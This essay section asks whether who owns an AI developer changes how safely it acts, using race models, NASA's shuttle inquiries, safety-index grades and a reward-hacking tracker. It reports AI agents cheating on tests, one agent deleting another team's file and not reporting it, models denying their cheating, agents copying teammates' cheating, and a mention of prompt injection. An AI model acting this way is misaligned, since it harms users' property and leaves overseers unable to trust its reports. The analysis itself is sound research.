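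### One careful laboratory or a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a newer model in which developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each developer gains from arriving early, but all of them bear the danger that its speed creates. Gan starts from an illustrative scenario in which three racing developers have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe:

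| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: three developers race | 75% |
| A fourth developer joins | 81% |
| Only two developers race | 53% |
| One of the three slows to the pace that would suit them all best | 57% |
| A rule slows all three, by a year at most | 47% |
| A rule slows all three to the pace that would suit them all best | 6% |

A careful public laboratory that replaced one of the three would achieve only about a quarter of what a common rule could. Even a rule that delayed every developer by at most a year would do slightly better than removing a competitor. The 75% starting risk is an assumption, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher answers a less specific question with 5–10%. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the full common rule still lowers it to about 4%. The model leaves out foreign developers, so it probably overstates how much either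 a national rule or a merger of American companies could lower the risk.

Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of independent directors, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race.

Schneier and Sanders want publicly owned models to be open and transparent, which could make the race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows and 42% if everybody does. In Gan's model, by contrast, developers slow down when they all publish every finding immediately, because then nobody can get ahead. A public laboratory that published its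 work while its rivals kept theirs secret would instead help those rivals catch up.

### Public laboratories so far

Existing public laboratories have been too far behind to put pressure on frontier developers. The larger of Switzerland's two Apertus models has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its makers trained it on about 15 trillion fragments of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each fragment, so this model needed about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ that Belfield describes as the standard threshold for extra government scrutiny in 2024.

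Besides the training data, the Swiss team published its steps for removing personal information and toxic text, and a charter for how the model should handle contested questions. This work mostly concerns privacy, copyright and offensive or biased answers. It addresses weapons and loss of control much less, which would be more worrying if Apertus were more capable.

Singapore's national AI programme makes the SEA-LION models, which specialise in Southeast Asian languages. It built several versions by further training models from companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documentation for some versions warned that the developers had not aligned them for safety and told users to do their own safety training. But in May 2025 the Singapore government published a list of AI safety research priorities drawn up with researchers from several countries, including the United States and China.

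The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more about catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it released a framework for managing them, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and a study that tested leading models for skills such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves. The study found that no model had crossed the laboratory's "red lines", though some had passed its early-warning thresholds. That month the laboratory also released its own large scientific model, Intern-S1, but built it on a model from Alibaba, an investor-owned company.

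None of these laboratories has led a close race, so NASA, the American space agency, is a better example of how a public body behaves under pressure.

### Deadlines and dissent at NASA

Organisations can rush without a profit motive. NASA has no shareholders, yet two inquiries into lost space shuttles found that it had given in to deadline pressure.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where the cold had stiffened the rubber seals. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had warned about this the evening before. The company at first advised against launching below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. During a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

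The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing objections. One NASA project manager testified that he had chosen not to report the matter to the next level. Another had waived a launch restriction for six flights in a row without his superiors' knowledge, though the restriction had been imposed because of damage to the seals. The Commission also noted that nobody had invited a safety representative to the conference call or put one on the team that managed the countdown.

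NASA had been trying to fly far more often than it could manage. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Presidential Commission found that the nine flights it made in 1985 had already strained the system.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, although the original design allowed almost none. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers had started to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off in October 2002, NASA asked for an explanation but postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch.

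NASA's most important deadline was political. The International Space Station was $4bn over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put the agency on probation. To regain their trust, NASA planned to deliver an important section of the station on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten shuttle launches in less than 16 months, with a shuttle budget and workforce that had shrunk by more than 40% in a decade.

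In *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, Cowing (2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the head of the inquiry, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* mentions barriers inside NASA that "stifled professional differences of opinion". While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing, and managers cancelled the request.

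NASA's leaders feared losing political support much as a company's leaders fear losing investors. Production targets put similar pressure on China's state mines, where deaths rose sharply during the Great Leap Forward, and on the officials responsible for Chernobyl. A government laboratory that had promised a president a new model by a certain date might well find it hard to delay.

The inquiries do not show that a private operator would have been more careful. Thiokol was a private company, and its managers gave in to pressure from NASA, an important customer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that NASA's decision to give much of the shuttle work to a single contractor had by itself added technical risk. Inquiries into disasters also contain little about the launches NASA sensibly postponed. It had delayed Challenger's launch by a day because of high winds, for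 example.

But everyone can agree on the wind speed, whereas people are likely to disagree about a worrying test result from an AI model, as the engineers and managers did about the seals. A public developer would need a way for the people who ran the test to take their objections directly to whoever approves the release, and preferably to an outside regulator as well.

### Concentrated power and its misuse

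A government that controlled the only frontier developer could use it to spy on its citizens, manipulate voters or threaten other countries. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project comes last on avoiding misuse, avoiding a hostile race and keeping the peace, and first only on security. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but Anthropic's dispute with the US military lends some support to the worry about misuse. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company would have had no independent management to refuse the use of its models for mass surveillance.

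Supporters of public control can reply that a few companies already hold most of this power, and that voters cannot remove those companies' leaders. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to supervise a public developer more strictly than venture capitalists have supervised private ones. This would be an advantage if Congress and the courts could see what the developer was doing, but the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Belfield notes that its managers hid its funding from Congress and even from the vice-president, and that the public had no chance to debate whether to build or use the bomb.

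An allied project would make some kinds of misuse harder, because a US president would have to deceive or persuade several governments. Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every partner had approved it cryptographically. But he thinks the US government would probably insist on making the final decisions, and that allies would mainly have the right to be consulted and to leave. Under those terms, a British or Japanese voter would have little say over a dangerous release.

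Belfield argues that a large lead over China would give the allies time to test their models properly. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a leader can choose complete safety when its lead is at least as large as its rivals' enmity. But shutting China out could increase its enmity as well as the allies' lead. Belfield suggests reassuring China with inspections and edited test results, which would be easier to arrange with a joint project than with a secret national one.

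### Security and the loss of staff

The strongest argument for a national project may be that it could protect its models from theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The top two levels are meant to withstand attacks by foreign states, and no AI company had reached level three in 2024. A government can vet staff, ban personal phones and put its intelligence agencies in charge of security, though the Manhattan Project did much of this and still employed several Soviet spies.

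Secrecy can also make a race worse. In the 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and Belfield says secrecy contributed to these panics. Officials who don't know what a rival can do may assume the worst, unlike the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which are safest when they know nothing. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check a laboratory's safety tests.

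Strict security could drive away researchers, many of whom are foreign citizens or would dislike working in windowless rooms without their phones. Pay is a bigger problem, because most US federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Schneier and Sanders would pay civil-service rates and let anyone who objected leave. But if the government took over only OpenAI and Anthropic, many of their researchers could go to Google, Meta or xAI, which would strengthen the investor-owned companies the takeover was supposed to improve on.

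The government could pay more if it copied the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Private contractors or universities run nearly all of them, and most of their staff are not civil servants. This arrangement would help with recruitment, but it would put a contractor between the public owner and the people doing the work, as at Hanford and Rocky Flats.

Buying the companies would also be expensive. OpenAI was recently valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the two would cost $2.75 trillion. Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely because of this cost, and because taking the companies without paying would meet fierce legal and political opposition. Schneier and Sanders would avoid most of the cost by waiting for a crash, but their plan couldn't make the companies safer while they are thriving.

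### Relying on a single project

A single project, like a laboratory owned jointly by rivals, could build the same hidden faults into every product. A thief would also need to break into only one place, and researchers looking for faults would have fewer independent models to compare. Belfield accepts that a merged project could discourage variety and impose one approach on everybody.

A country that depends on one project may also be reluctant to stop it. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission found that relying on the shuttle as the nation's main launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often, according to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. The commission advised against depending on a single launcher again. No shuttle flew for more than two and a half years after the accident.

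Keeping two or three public laboratories would make it easier to suspend one, but it would also bring back some of the race. I think a small number of laboratories under the same rules would be safer than either a single project or an open race, because a regulator could stop one laboratory without stopping the country's AI research or letting a less careful rival take the lead. The government would not need to own any of them.

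## Whether AI developers with different owners behave differently today

Frontier developers already have several kinds of owner, so we can check whether the ones with unusual owners behave more carefully. Two public scorecards help with this, one that grades companies' safety practices and one that measures how often their models cheat.

### Ownership and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gave them public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

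| Developer | Who held control in mid-2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A purpose trust and the stockholders | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Its founder | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | Its founders and other shareholders | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | A group of Alibaba's senior managers | 0.87 | D- | D- |
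| xAI | Elon Musk | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its founder | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral (France) | Its founders and other shareholders | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

The two developers with a trust or a nonprofit ranked first and second. A random ranking would put them there one time in 36, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The founders' beliefs are a much likelier explanation for the differences between developers. People who worry about dangerous AI may both set up a trust and hire safety researchers, so the trust may not be the reason for the research. DeepMind's founders wanted legal independence from Google and never got it, yet DeepMind scored only 0.27 points lower than OpenAI. Anthropic and xAI both started as benefit corporations, but their scores are two points apart.

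The companies also differ in country, age and wealth. None of the three Chinese companies scored above 0.88, and the institute thinks their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. It is also a young company with far less money than Alphabet. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of these other differences.

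The index also rewards companies for publishing what they do, so a careful but secretive developer would get a poor grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the governance grades, in which experts may have counted ownership itself by giving credit for a trust or a nonprofit. The published grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, which is the same order.

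### How often the models cheat

AI agents sometimes find a way to pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

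| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic again do best, with the seven lowest rates between them. But the rates of two Google models differ by 55 percentage points. Google would rank third of the four developers in the table if judged by Gemini 4 Neon, and last if judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's rate fell by ten points between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Differences in training and model size can evidently matter a great deal under a single owner.

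The estimates are also imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon.

The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent's surroundings can change its behaviour too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 33% of agents cheated when they could see no earlier work by teammates, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate get away with cheating. A developer's score would therefore depend partly on whether the tester ran its agents alone or in teams.

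Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and OpenAI's models did best on the test. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and follows a written policy on conflicts. These ties don't show that the results are biased, but similar results from a tester with no links to the companies would be reassuring.

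The UK government's AI Security Institute has run a different test of cheating, using cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models tested cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

Even an accurate cheating rate is a poor measure of total harm. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and does a million tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times a day, while one that cheats in 50.9% of runs but does only 10,000 tasks a day would cheat about 5,100 times. A more capable model might also do more damage each time. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only four months before OpenAI released the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table.

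### Delays and withheld models

A low cheating rate may show that a developer is good at training models, but it does not show that the developer would withhold one. Past decisions to withhold a model are better evidence of that, and developers with very different owners have made such decisions.

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a pure nonprofit, withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might use it to produce misleading text at scale. It released the full model that November. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. Google, a listed company, kept its LaMDA chatbot from general public use, partly because of worries about safety and its reputation.

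OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within four months, Anthropic and Google had both opened chatbots to outside users. Both had been willing to wait, but neither waited long once a rival had a popular product. Competition seems to have influenced the timing more than the difference in ownership did.

Developers also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta put off its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, reportedly because its performance was disappointing. Governments can cause delays too. The public had to wait until 9 July for GPT-5.6 because the US government wanted time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). Neither kind of delay is evidence about what the owners wanted.

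The retreat from promises to pause supports the same conclusion as the events of 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. A trust, a nonprofit and two sets of founders with extra votes had influence over these companies, but none of them preserved the pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that governments had not yet established a lasting alternative.

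It matters, too, who inside a company can stop a launch. The index's recommendations describe similar weaknesses under different owners:

- At OpenAI, the company's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The nonprofit's safety committee would have to learn of the disagreement before it could step in.
- At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives.
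- At xAI, no procedure connects a dangerous test result to the decision to release.

### Outside testing and spending

Testing by outsiders before a release takes time and can produce embarrassing results, so a company that allows it shows some willingness to be careful. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the index, partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same grade, C+, so Google DeepMind, a division of a listed company, did about as well as the two developers with special structures. Meta got a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four companies an F.

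The number of outside tests can be misleading. A tester who gets a model two days before launch is unlikely to find a subtle fault, and the company has little time to fix one. It would be more useful to know how long testers had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and whether the company changed its plans because of what they found.

Safety spending is harder to compare. Ordinary accounting rules do not require even listed companies to report safety research separately, and companies can define it differently. One might include work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, which it would pay for anyway, while another might count only research on keeping models under control. OpenAI's dispute over what its 20% computing pledge covered shows how much the definition can matter. A fairer comparison would use the audited share of computing power that each company gives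 to a fixed list of safety tasks.

### The same company before and after a change

Following one company through a change of owner or legal form, as the studies of American reactors and water systems did, is a better test than comparing different companies, because its founders, country and history mostly stay the same. Several changes at AI developers could allow it:

| Change | Effect on control | Effect on the residual claim |
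|---|---|---|
| OpenAI created a capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board stayed in charge | Investors gained a limited claim |
| xAI dropped its benefit status, by May 2024 | Musk stayed in charge | None |
| OpenAI removed the caps, October 2025 | The nonprofit stayed in charge | Investors' claim lost its limit |
| SpaceX absorbed xAI, February 2026, and went public in June | Musk stayed in charge | Shared with SpaceX's other shareholders |
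| Anthropic went public, November 2026 | The founders gained 50.1% of the general vote | Public shareholders gained a claim |

These cases are mostly evidence about changes in financial claims or legal form. None of them transferred control from investors to a government, a nonprofit or a cooperative, which is the change reformers usually want. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 did transfer control, but DeepMind had hardly any products then, so there were no earlier releases to compare with later ones.

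The index's winter edition came out in December 2025, little more than a month after OpenAI removed the caps, so it can serve as an approximate baseline for the company. By the following summer edition, OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ to a C, though its score was only 0.02 short of a C+. Of the seven other companies in both editions, three also fell, three kept the same grade and one rose. OpenAI's small drop is therefore no real evidence that removing the caps made it less careful.

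Earlier grades don't help much. OpenAI got a D+ or lower in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Its grade then rose during a year in which the company tried to end the nonprofit's control. Some of the improvement may be due to a change in graders, since the 2024 panel was partly different.

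xAI fell from a D to an F after SpaceX absorbed it. But DeepSeek fell just as far, and its founder controlled it throughout. The evidence for the summer edition stopped on 3 June, too early to show much about SpaceX's listing that month. Nor can the index test what happened when xAI gave up its benefit status, because the first edition appeared about six months after the change.

Anthropic's listing is a better test, because scores from before it already exist. The company had a C+ in July, and Claude Fable 5.2, which it released shortly before the listing, cheated in 4.1% of runs. A higher rate in its next model would not be enough to blame public shareholders, because the rate changed by ten percentage points between two earlier models without any listing. A difference-in-differences comparison of how long Anthropic and its rivals test models before release would be more informative.

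A reliable answer would take many releases. Suppose Anthropic's testing times typically vary by about 20 days from one model to the next. With eight releases before the listing and eight after, the two averages would often differ by ten days by chance alone. Detecting a real ten-day drop with reasonable confidence would take about 32 releases on each side, which is four years before and four years after at eight releases a year. Pooling data from several companies that changed owner would give an answer sooner, if they published the dates when each model finished training, reached outside testers, and reached customers.
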